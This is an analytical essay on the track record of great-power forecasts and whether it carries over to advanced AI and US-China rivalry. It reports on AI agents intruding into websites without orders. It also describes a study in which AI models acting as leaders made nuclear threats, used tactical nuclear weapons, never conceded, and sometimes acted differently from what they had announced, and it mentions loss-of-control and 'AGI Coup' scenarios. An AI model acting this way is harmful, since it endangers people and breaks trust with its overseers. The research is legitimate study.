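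In 2000, Waltz was less apologetic about his forecast that NATO would dwindle and finally disappear. He maintained that in a basic sense it had disappeared, because it no longer protected its members against anyone in particular. He thought the organization survived mainly because the United States wanted it to, and that realists had failed to predict this because of "an underestimation of America's folly". His claim that NATO had in a basic sense disappeared has looked weaker since 2022, when its members again began arming against Russia.

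Waltz's newer forecasts in that article have a mixed record. He thought China could keep growing by 7 to 9% a year for another decade or more, and it averaged about 10% in the 2000s. He also expected Europe to count for little in world politics unless Germany led a coalition. He thought Japan's reluctance to build nuclear weapons would fade with memories of the Second World War. Japan still has no nuclear weapons, but Waltz didn't say when its reluctance would fade.

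In 1999, Wohlforth forecast that no state would match the United States in any major element of power for many decades. His forecast held for about two decades. Whether it still holds depends on how "great power" is defined, which scholars dispute. Lind now counts China as a great power, while Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks still argue that only the United States qualifies.

*Understanding America's Contested Primacy* (Edelman, 2010) describes how the US National Intelligence Council sharply changed its forecast within four years. In its earlier report, the council expected the United States to remain the most important single country in 2020. In November 2008, during the Iraq war and a financial crisis, it forecast that the world would have several great powers by 2025. The earlier forecast held up better. The council was right in 2008 that wealth would keep moving from West to East, but by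 Lind's measure the result was two great powers, not several.

### Who would overtake whom

Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) argued that leading states decline when their military commitments outgrow their economies, and that the United States was running this risk. Kennedy expected the US share of world power to shrink gradually, and he was partly right. Adjusted for price differences between countries, the US share of world output has fallen from over a fifth in 1987 to about 15%. At market exchange rates, it is still about a quarter, not much less than in 1987.

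Kennedy's timing was unlucky, though. The Soviet Union was the first to decline sharply, and Singer notes that Kennedy had expected it to continue as a heavily armed superpower. By 2002, Kennedy wrote that the gap in power between the United States and other countries was the largest there had ever been.

Forecasts of Soviet economic primacy did much worse, since Soviet national income never overtook America's. In the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, Paul Samuelson suggested that it might do so as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. The 1980 edition gave a range of 2002 to 2012, which was almost as far away as the earlier range had been in 1961.

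In 1970 the futurist Herman Kahn forecast that Japan's income per head would pass America's around 1990 and that its economy would match America's in size around 2000. He was right about income per head at market exchange rates, which was higher in Japan for most of the 1990s, in large part because the yen was strong. But in 2000 Japan's economy was only about half the size of America's. In *The Coming War with Japan* (1991), George Friedman and Meredith LeBard argued that Japan and the United States were heading for another war, but the countries remain close allies.

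Forecasts of when China's GDP will pass America's at market exchange rates have changed even more. The best known come from Goldman Sachs, *The Economist*, and the Centre for Economics and Business Research (CEBR), a British consultancy.

| Forecaster | Published | Year China would overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2003 | About 2040 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2007 | 2027 |
| *The Economist* | 2010 | 2019 |
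| CEBR | 2020 | 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2022 | About 2035 |
| CEBR | 2022 | 2036 |

Only one forecast in the table has passed its deadline: *The Economist*'s, which had China's GDP catching up with America's in 2019. China's GDP that year was about two-thirds of America's. *The Economist* published its assumptions, so the error can be traced. It expected China to grow by 7.75% a year and the United States by 2.5%, which was nearly right. It also expected Chinese prices to rise 2.5 points faster than American ones, and the yuan to gain 3% a year against the dollar. Together these assumptions closed the gap by about 10.75% a year. Chinese inflation turned out lower, and the yuan was slightly weaker in 2019 than in 2010. More than half of the expected catch-up depended on prices and exchange rates, which theories of great-power rise don't cover.

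Forecasts of when China's GDP will overtake America's have shifted so much because modest changes in the inputs move the date by many years. If China's GDP is a fraction r of America's and grows faster by d a year, it catches up after ln(1/r)/d years. With r at 0.75 and d at 4%, roughly how things looked in 2021, that takes about seven years. With r at 0.65 and d at 2%, it takes about 22. A single overtaking date therefore implies far more precision than the forecaster has.

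### China as a challenger

Organski's forecast about China is the most impressive in this literature. In 1958, when China was poor and mostly agricultural, he expected it to become the world's most powerful country and thought the only question was when. His reason, which power transition theorists still give, was that China's huge population would eventually industrialize. China now ranks second, or first by GDP adjusted for prices. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, add that Organski was much more cautious than his successors about whether China's rise would lead to war.

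Organski's theory correctly predicted which state would grow, but it was a poor guide to which side other states would take. He expected the United States and the Soviet Union to ally against China, even though the Soviet Union and China were both communist. About fifty years later, World Politics Review's *A Second Tour Through the ‘Second World’* judged that he had been far ahead of his time, and itself predicted that the West would have to rescue Russia from China's embrace within a decade or two. Organski was right that a shared ideology wouldn't hold China and the Soviet Union together. But when the two fell out, it was China that moved toward the United States in 1972, and since 2022 Russia has drawn closer to China and further from the West.

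In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer used offensive realism to predict that a rich China would try to dominate Asia, that trade would not make it content with American leadership, and that the United States would turn from engaging China to containing it. Most American officials disagreed at the time. China's military buildup and its claims in the South China Sea support these predictions, as do the American tariffs of 2018 and chip controls of 2022. But Mearsheimer also argued in the book that the existing arrangements in Europe and Northeast Asia would not last until 2020, and American troops were still in Germany, Japan and South Korea that year.

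### New weapons and new kinds of war

In the 1990s many American strategists forecast a "revolution in military affairs". They expected sensors, precision weapons and computer networks to change war as much as tanks and aircraft had between the world wars. Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought American commanders would be able to see nearly everything important on a battlefield two hundred miles across.

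American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, then spent years fighting insurgents whom their sensors couldn't distinguish from civilians. A version of what Owens described did appear in Ukraine after 2022, where drones make it hard for either side to move unseen near the front. The forecasters largely predicted what sensors would do, but they misjudged who would benefit. Owens had expected an American advantage, whereas in Ukraine both armies have the technology and neither can advance quickly.

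Warnings of decisive cyberwar have proved less accurate. In *Cyber War* (2010), Richard Clarke and Robert Knake described an attack that could cripple the United States in fifteen minutes, and in 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The political scientist Thomas Rid disagreed in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, an article in which he expected cyberattacks to remain tools of sabotage, espionage and subversion. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a good test. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems just before the invasion, but Ukraine's government and army kept communicating. Rid has been right so far, though neither side gave a date for its prediction.

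Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution is unusual in having reviewed his own forecasts. In 2000 he estimated how much 29 kinds of military technology would change by 2020, and expected revolutionary change only in computers. He expected ships, vehicles, aircraft and explosives to improve slowly. In a review published in 2018, he found that much of the forecast was correct but that he had been too cautious about robotics. His categories were broad, and he judged their accuracy himself. Even so, assessing each technology separately proved more accurate than the general claim that everything was about to change.

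### The score

| Forecast | Basis | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947: contained, the Soviet Union will break up or mellow | Study of Soviet politics | It did, after four decades | Right, but late |
| 1958: China will become the strongest state | Power transition | Second, or first by one measure | Partly right |
| 1958: Americans and Soviets will ally against China | Power transition | China sided with the United States, and Russia later with China | Wrong so far |
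| 1961: Soviet income may pass America's by 1997 | Extrapolated growth | The Soviet Union collapsed | Wrong |
| 1970: Japan's economy will match America's by 2000 | Extrapolated growth | It reached about half | Wrong |
| 1980s: the Soviet empire will come apart | Geopolitical overextension | It did, sooner than expected | Right |
| 1987: the United States will decline gradually and the Soviet Union will endure | Military overstretch | Slow American decline by one measure, Soviet collapse | Partly right |
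| 1990: Europe will be less stable if the superpowers leave | Structural realism | The United States stayed | Not testable |
| 1993: without nuclear weapons, Ukraine can't deter Russia | Realism | Russia invaded | Right |
| 1993: Germany, Japan and China will balance the United States | Balance of power | Only China rose | Mostly wrong |
| 1990s: sensors will give American commanders a clear view of the battlefield | Military-technical revolution | Both sides in Ukraine have them | Partly right |
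| 1999: no rival will match the United States for many decades | Unipolar stability | True for about two | Partly right |
| 2000: military technology will mostly change slowly, except computers | Review of each technology | Robotics moved faster | Mostly right |
| 2001: a rich China and the United States will become rivals | Offensive realism | They did | Right |
| 2008: several great powers by 2025 | Economic trends | Two, by Lind's count | Partly right |
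| 2010: China's GDP will pass America's in 2019 | Growth, prices and currency | It reached about two-thirds | Wrong |
| 2010–2012: a decisive cyberattack is coming | Dependence on networks | None yet | Not testable without a date |

This table can't give a reliable success rate, because it contains the forecasts people remember, which are the spectacular ones, whether right or wrong. It suggests that the theories have been better for predicting which states would become rivals than for predicting when, or how third states would respond. Every growth extrapolation in the table with a firm date that has now passed was wrong.

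### What larger samples show

To measure how well experts forecast, a researcher has to collect predictions before knowing which will be memorable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this from the mid-1980s to 2003 and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He gathered more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. They typically estimated how likely something, such as a country's defense spending, was to rise, fall or stay about the same.

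On average, the experts did only slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal chances, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Specialists did hardly better than well-informed people from other fields.

How the experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than what they knew. Tetlock used an old distinction between "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many ideas. The foxes forecast better. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialty, where they knew enough to explain away any evidence that didn't fit. This suggests that forecasting from any single theory of international relations is likely to be less accurate than combining several.

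Later work was more encouraging about short-range forecasts. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a tournament in which teams forecast hundreds of events. It graded the forecasts by Brier score, on which lower is better. In its simplest form, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

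Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the tournament's winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some of them in probability, put the best 2% into teams of "superforecasters" and combined the estimates. By Tetlock's account, the project beat the official comparison group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead. But most of the questions closed within about a year and had unambiguous answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast who will lead the world in twenty years.

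Tetlock and three colleagues later scored forecasts for much longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances that particular countries would get nuclear weapons, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation, even over 25 years, so some long-range knowledge about world politics does exist. They did not beat generalists on borders over any of these periods, and accuracy on borders also fell faster with time. A border can move because one government falls, whereas nuclear programs take years and leave traces.

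### Statistical models of conflict

Much of the evidence for theories of war consists of statistically significant relationships, and these can be nearly useless for prediction. In *The Perils of Policy by P-Value* (2010), Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke re-examined two of the most influential statistical studies of civil war. They counted a predicted chance above 50% as a forecast of war. By that standard, one model predicted none of 107 outbreaks, while the other predicted 3 of 46 and produced five false alarms. Several statistically significant variables added almost nothing to the models' ability to predict.

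A condition can have a statistically significant effect on the risk of war without improving forecasts, because wars are rare. Suppose that war breaks out in 1% of the years in a large sample, and that some condition doubles the risk. With enough data, the effect will be highly significant. Yet a country with that condition still has a 98% chance of peace in any given year, so the best forecast for it is peace, as it is for every other country. The studies concerned civil wars, of which there have been many. Lebow and Valentino found that power transitions between great powers are very rare, so a comparable test of power transition theory would have almost no cases to count.

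Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested the standard measure of power in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019). Researchers usually compare two states by their capability ratio, which is one state's share of their combined score on CINC, an index of six indicators including population, steel, energy and soldiers. Carroll and Kenkel found that this ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting the results of militarized disputes since 1816, most of which ended in stalemate. They then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same six indicators, and it was about ten times better. The indicators therefore contain some information about who wins, but most of it is lost when CINC averages them.

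The choice of measure also changed a conclusion about war. An earlier study had examined how the chance of conflict depends on whether each state's benefits from the existing order match its power. Carroll and Kenkel repeated the study with their own measure of power and found, contrary to the original result, that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits was much stronger than its rival. This gives little support to power transition theory, which expects the most danger when states are nearly equal in power.

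The capability ratio's record at predicting dispute outcomes may understate how much power matters. A state that expects to lose usually gives in before a dispute becomes militarized, so the data overrepresent disputes whose outcome was in doubt. Power could determine most of what states get from one another and still predict the outcomes of these disputes poorly. Beckley reports that his measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, identifies the winners of past disputes and wars more often than GDP or CINC does. This supports his measure, but he knew the outcomes when he proposed it.

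Several groups now publish conflict forecasts regularly, so anyone can check them. One of the best known is ViEWS, a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Every month it forecasts deaths from armed conflict up to three years ahead, by country and, in some regions, by squares of land about 55 kilometers across. Its models rely heavily on where people have been fighting recently, so they are good at identifying places where violence will continue but much worse at predicting the start of a war in a peaceful country.

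In 2020 the project's leaders invited other teams to forecast changes in the level of violence in Africa several months ahead. Some entries improved on simple benchmarks, but a forecast of no change was very hard to beat when scored by average error. Tetlock found something similar about extrapolation. These models also learn from thousands of months of fighting in dozens of countries, while a model of war between the United States and China would have no such data.

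### Can a theory be right without a date?

Waltz replied to his critics that a structural theory can't predict when events will happen, because it describes the pressures on states and not how governments respond to them. He thought the new balance of power was emerging slowly by the standards of the 1990s, but that later historians would see the change as quick. In *The Future of International Relations Theory?*, Drezner allows that theorists in the field should perhaps just be more modest about prediction.

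This is a fair defense of the theories. Geologists can't predict when a fault will next produce a large earthquake, and nobody concludes that they don't understand faults. But geologists can usually estimate how often a fault slips, while structural theories of world politics don't provide a comparable rate.

A forecaster needs to estimate how likely an event is each year. Suppose a theory holds only that other states will eventually balance against a leader. If the chance of this is 2% a year, there is an 18% chance that it will happen within ten years. If it is 20% a year, the chance is 89%. Both rates are consistent with the theory, but a government would prepare for them very differently. Twenty years without balancing would be unsurprising if the yearly chance were 2%, but would have only about a 1% chance of happening if it were 20%. By 2013, someone who had stated a rate in 1993 would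 therefore have learned a great deal about whether it was right, while someone who had predicted only eventual balancing would have had no reason to revise the forecast.

The defense also weakens the evidence from some of the theories' successes. If a balance that took thirty years to form counts in favor of Waltz and Layne, it is hard to say what would have counted against them. Mearsheimer's forecast about China is more impressive than theirs because, given American policy in 2001, it had a good chance of being wrong.

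Conditional forecasts avoid part of the problem. Singer argues that they are the most useful kind for a government, which wants to know what would follow from each of its options. Some are useful even if they turn out false, because people act on them. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975 unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. There were far fewer, partly because governments negotiated a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennan's forecast was off by about three decades, but his advice to be patient was still good because the West could follow it without knowing how long it would have to wait. A government deciding whether to fight a preventive war this year has no use for a forecast that far off, because its choice depends on the date.

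## Whether that record carries over to advanced AI

Past mistakes are a reason to distrust forecasts about AI only if the new forecasts resemble the old ones. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. Forecasts about AI and the great powers rely on the same theories.
2. The assumptions behind those theories still hold.
3. The contest over AI is similar enough to past cases for the same mistakes to recur.

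Each of these three premises is only partly true. If all three were completely true, a forecast that AI will put one country far ahead by 2035 would deserve about as much trust as Samuelson's forecasts of when the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

### How much of a forecast comes from the theories

The first premise applies mainly to the later steps of a forecast. AI forecasters supply the first step, in which AI gains capability, and economists supply much of the second, in which a state turns that capability into output. The failure to foresee the end of the Cold War is evidence about how well anyone can predict China's response to an American lead or India's choice of side, but not about whether AI research will speed itself up.

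The theories were better at identifying future rivals than at predicting dates, so their record gives strong reason to doubt any forecast that names the year of a war, but little reason to doubt that the United States and China will compete over AI.

Even this conclusion depends on very few cases. Four of Mearsheimer's forecasts can now be checked. He was right about Ukraine and about China's rivalry with the United States, but wrong that Germany would reject NATO and that American troops would leave Europe and Asia by 2020. If these were four independent trials, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 7% and 93%, so a record this short can't show whether a theory is good or bad.

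### Which assumptions AI weakens

Most of the theories treat a state as one decision-maker, so an attack is taken as a sign of what that state wants. Private AI developers make that inference less reliable. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how one government could assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. None of the historical cases behind the theories includes an intrusion that nobody ordered.

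Faster change makes forecasting harder in another way. Tetlock found that experts' accuracy on some questions fell as they looked further ahead, presumably because more had time to change. If AI packed ten years of economic change into two, a two-year forecast might be about as hard as a ten-year forecast used to be. But forecasters would learn about their mistakes sooner and could correct them.

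Someone who defends a forecast by arguing that AI is too new for a theory's past failures to count must also disregard its past successes, which leaves the theory untested. Suppose a theory implies an 80% chance of some event, and a forecaster would estimate 30% without it. If a poor record persuades the forecaster to give the theory 40% of the weight, the combined forecast is 50%. If the forecaster then decides that the record is irrelevant to AI and gives the theory half the weight, the forecast rises to 55%, still far below 80%. If a good record had instead persuaded the forecaster to give the theory 80% of the weight, the same decision would lower the forecast from 70% to 55%.

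Some arguments depend less on history. Fearon's account of the commitment problem is a deduction, so it applies to AI if its assumptions hold. But whether the model predicts war or peace depends on how far AI will reduce a rival's chance of winning a war and how much damage the war would do, and nobody can deduce either.

### A likely path and a likely outcome

If each of the five steps from a capable machine to a changed world is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. The steps don't have to be independent, because each 80% already accounts for the earlier ones.

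Small changes in the probability of each step change the 33% estimate a lot. If each step is 90% likely, the whole path is 59% likely, and if each is 70% likely, the path is 17% likely. Nobody can estimate these steps to within ten percentage points, so the 33% is much less precise than it looks.

The 33% is also the chance of only one path, and others may lead to the same outcome. The United States could pull far ahead of China because of a long Chinese financial crisis, or because AI improved American weapons before it had much effect on the economy. If such alternatives produced the outcome in a quarter of the cases where the main path failed, they would add about 17 percentage points, for a total of 50%. A critic who multiplies the five probabilities and stops at 33% has shown that the predicted sequence is probably wrong in some detail, but not that the outcome is unlikely. Alternative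 paths matter even more for forecasts of war, since a crisis over Taiwan could start one without any of the steps involving AI.

### How well experts have predicted AI progress

Recent forecasts of the first step have often been too slow. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked superforecasters and specialists how AI would perform on several difficult tests. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

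The institute published a review that year covering this question and three AI benchmarks. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Knowing the subject helped here, unlike in most of the political forecasts Tetlock studied, but both groups were badly wrong. Four questions are a small sample, and because they all concern one fast-moving field, one unexpected advance could have caused all four errors.

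Forecasts about the use of AI have sometimes been wrong in the other direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI methods, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. A decade later, hospitals still employ many radiologists. Hinton's advice depended on what AI could do, which is what the tests measured, but also on how hospitals would use it, which belongs to the second step.

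Answers about more distant dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. RAND's 2025 report on AGI, discussed below, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave an even chance of machines doing every human task by 2047. In a survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Researchers who were asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a date of 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks. A political forecast that starts from one of these dates is subject to the same disagreement.

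If the first step became certain, the chance of the five-step path would rise only from 33% to 41%. Underestimating AI progress is therefore a reason to take forecasts of a power shift more seriously, but most of their uncertainty remains.

### Scenarios in place of scored forecasts

Very few people have published forecasts about AI and the balance of power that could be scored for accuracy. Analysts have mostly used scenarios, games and models instead. The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents a prominent set of scenarios, classified by how many actors are in contention to develop AGI and by who gains.

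| Result | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the first scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The United States and its allies adopt it faster and restrict the supply of chips to their rivals, so their lead grows. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China have roughly equal AGI, and the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. The United States takes the lead in "The New '90s", and China does in "Authoritarian Advantage". In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", a war halts development.

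Pavel and colleagues list the assumptions behind the first scenario so that readers can judge them:

- The United States keeps its lead in research and in attracting talent.
- AGI is profitable enough for private companies to go on paying for it.
- Being ahead technically brings a geopolitical advantage, even against a rival that copies quickly.
- Allies cooperate, because the United States doesn't control the whole chip supply chain.
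- Developers can make AGI reliable and keep it under control.

They say it is unclear whether the third assumption is true. The theories of new industries, wide adoption and compounding leads also differ most on this assumption.

The United States gains in two of the eight scenarios, but that doesn't mean it has a 25% chance of gaining, because the researchers chose futures with large effects over probable ones. They then revised the scenarios after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They also assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world, so no scenario covers AGI that changes little. Nor is there a separate scenario in which the United States and China gain in proportion, which would leave the balance of power between them unchanged.

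Scenarios can even make forecasts worse. Tetlock asked some of his experts to imagine in detail how various futures might come about. They then gave the competing futures probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The open-minded "foxes", who were usually the better forecasters, made this mistake most.

An earlier RAND essay shows how hard it is to check this kind of work afterwards. One of its 2023 scenarios was a surprise Chinese breakthrough by Huawei, Baidu and a Beijing research academy. The Chinese model that did surprise the West, in January 2025, came from DeepSeek. The experts Pavel and colleagues consulted thought China was "highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI", but without a definition of a major advance, nobody can say whether DeepSeek proved them wrong. The essay also argued that AI lacked obvious inputs for governments to control, although the United States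 had restricted exports of AI chips a year earlier. In the 2025 report, chip controls are one of the main factors in how many actors can build AGI.

### Games with human players

Players in a game have to respond to one another's decisions, which a written scenario doesn't require. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players lead governments and AI companies. The facilitators saw races destabilize the simulated world and players make international agreements that later came under strain. Company and national interests often conflicted, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a race.

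*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants take the role of advisers to the American government. Each exercise presents a crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. The belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage pushed participants toward aggressive advice. This fits the argument that expecting a decisive lead makes a race more dangerous, whether or not such a lead is possible.

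The players in both kinds of game know that nobody will die, and the designers decide what AI can do and how fast it improves. If the rules give a decisive advantage to the first country to develop advanced AI, the game can show how people respond to that advantage, but it isn't evidence that the advantage would exist. Mathematical models have the same limitation because their results depend on the payoffs the modeler assumes. Root finds that the United States and China sabotage each other in a single-round game, but that cooperation to prevent the spread of AGI becomes possible when he adds growing risks such as misuse and loss of control to the payoffs.

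### Simulated nuclear crises between AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with AI. He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

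At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a built-in risk of accidents escalated already extreme moves. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding, even when it was losing.

Deadlines changed the results. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. It escalated when it faced certain defeat on a fixed date, which resembles the logic of preventive war. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of other details of those scenarios.

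Some games were set during a power transition. In one, Claude announced limited nuclear posturing on turn 40 and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike. It explained that "as the declining hegemon" it could not accept its rival's territorial gains, because the effects would spread around the world. Dale Copeland's theory predicts this kind of behavior from a declining dominant state.

But Claude may have behaved this way because it learned the theory from its training text, which includes decades of writing about hegemons, credibility and escalation. A model that repeats the theory gives no independent support for it. Training can't be the whole explanation, though, because some of the results contradict standard theory. For example, threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. The design of the game could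 also have caused these results, since every game had to have a winner.

The simulations are better evidence about how AI models behave than about how states do. If governments let such models advise them in a crisis, theories based on how frightened human leaders act may predict behavior less well. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a US-China crisis. Newer models may behave differently, and so may models that advise a president rather than play one.

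### American and Chinese talks on AI

Human control of military decisions became a subject of diplomacy during 2026. There was a narrow precedent in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024).

After meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The two leaders told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. At a second summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next round was planned for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish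 AI dialogue* (2026).

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again, including on chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centers.

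Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting that year. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", and the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

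An agreement without definitions or inspections is easy to make and to break. A commander who approves a list of targets in seconds would comply with it. It is still broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

### What the theories would have led one to expect

Few of the theories' authors made forecasts for 2026, so the middle column below is an interpretation of what each theory implies.

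| Theory | Expected by late 2026 | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading sectors | The country with the best AI companies starts to pull ahead | Most surveyed firms report no effect on productivity |
| Ding's diffusion theory | Little effect on output yet, and wider business use in the United States | Little effect so far, and no comparable data on Chinese firms |
| Compounding lead | AI speeds up AI research and the leader's advantage grows | Some feedback, probably not yet self-sustaining, and no agreed measure of the gap |
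| Nuclear deterrence | No direct war between nuclear powers | None |
| Power transition | More danger if China is near parity and dissatisfied | Peace and three summits, with both conditions in dispute |
| Preventive war | Sabotage or attack if either side expects a decisive shift | No publicly known attack on a rival's AI program |
| Waltz's balancing | Other states drift toward the weaker side | America's main Asian allies remain its allies |
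| Walt's balance of threat | China's wary neighbors stay close to the United States | They have |
| Copeland's trade expectations | China avoids relying on supplies it expects to lose | Few Chinese orders for the H200 chip, although licenses are available |
| Constructivism | Leaders' talk of a race encourages racing | Trump boasts of leading and rejects global rules, while Xi calls for cooperation |
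| Peaceful change | Coexistence alongside rivalry | Talks and new chip controls in the same month |

Peace is a poor test of two competing theories when both give it a similar probability. If one theory puts the risk of war at 3.4% a year, the rate implied by *The War Ledger*, and another puts it at 0.5%, a peaceful year is 96.6% likely under the first and 99.5% likely under the second. It would take about 23 peaceful years to double the odds in favor of the second.

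The economic rows don't show which theory is right either, because the United States is probably ahead in both building and using AI. The talks between the two governments don't settle it, since even rivals who distrust each other completely may want a hotline. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump is willing to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, the talks may depend on a lead that China is trying to close. CNAS finds that AGI is rising on the Chinese government's list of priorities but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. This is some evidence against the claim that both countries are already racing to build AGI.

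So far, America's allies have behaved more as Walt's theory predicts than as Waltz's does, though Waltz gave no date for his prediction. Xi has offered developing countries open-source AI as an alternative to Western systems, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), but offering software is a much weaker commitment than forming an alliance.

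Weak demand for H200 chips counts against the simple view that allowing trade creates dependence. Bessent attributes the lack of orders to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, which would fit either Copeland's argument or ordinary protectionism.

The speed of the diplomatic thaw is more informative. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* contrasts the May summit with the confrontations of spring 2025. Neither country's share of world power changed much in that year, so a theory based only on the distribution of power can't explain the thaw. Trade dependence might explain it, since both governments had learned how much damage the other could do by withholding chips or rare earths. Leaders also matter. Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article reports that many Chinese specialists credit the thaw to Trump personally and expect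 hostility to return once he leaves office, if not before.
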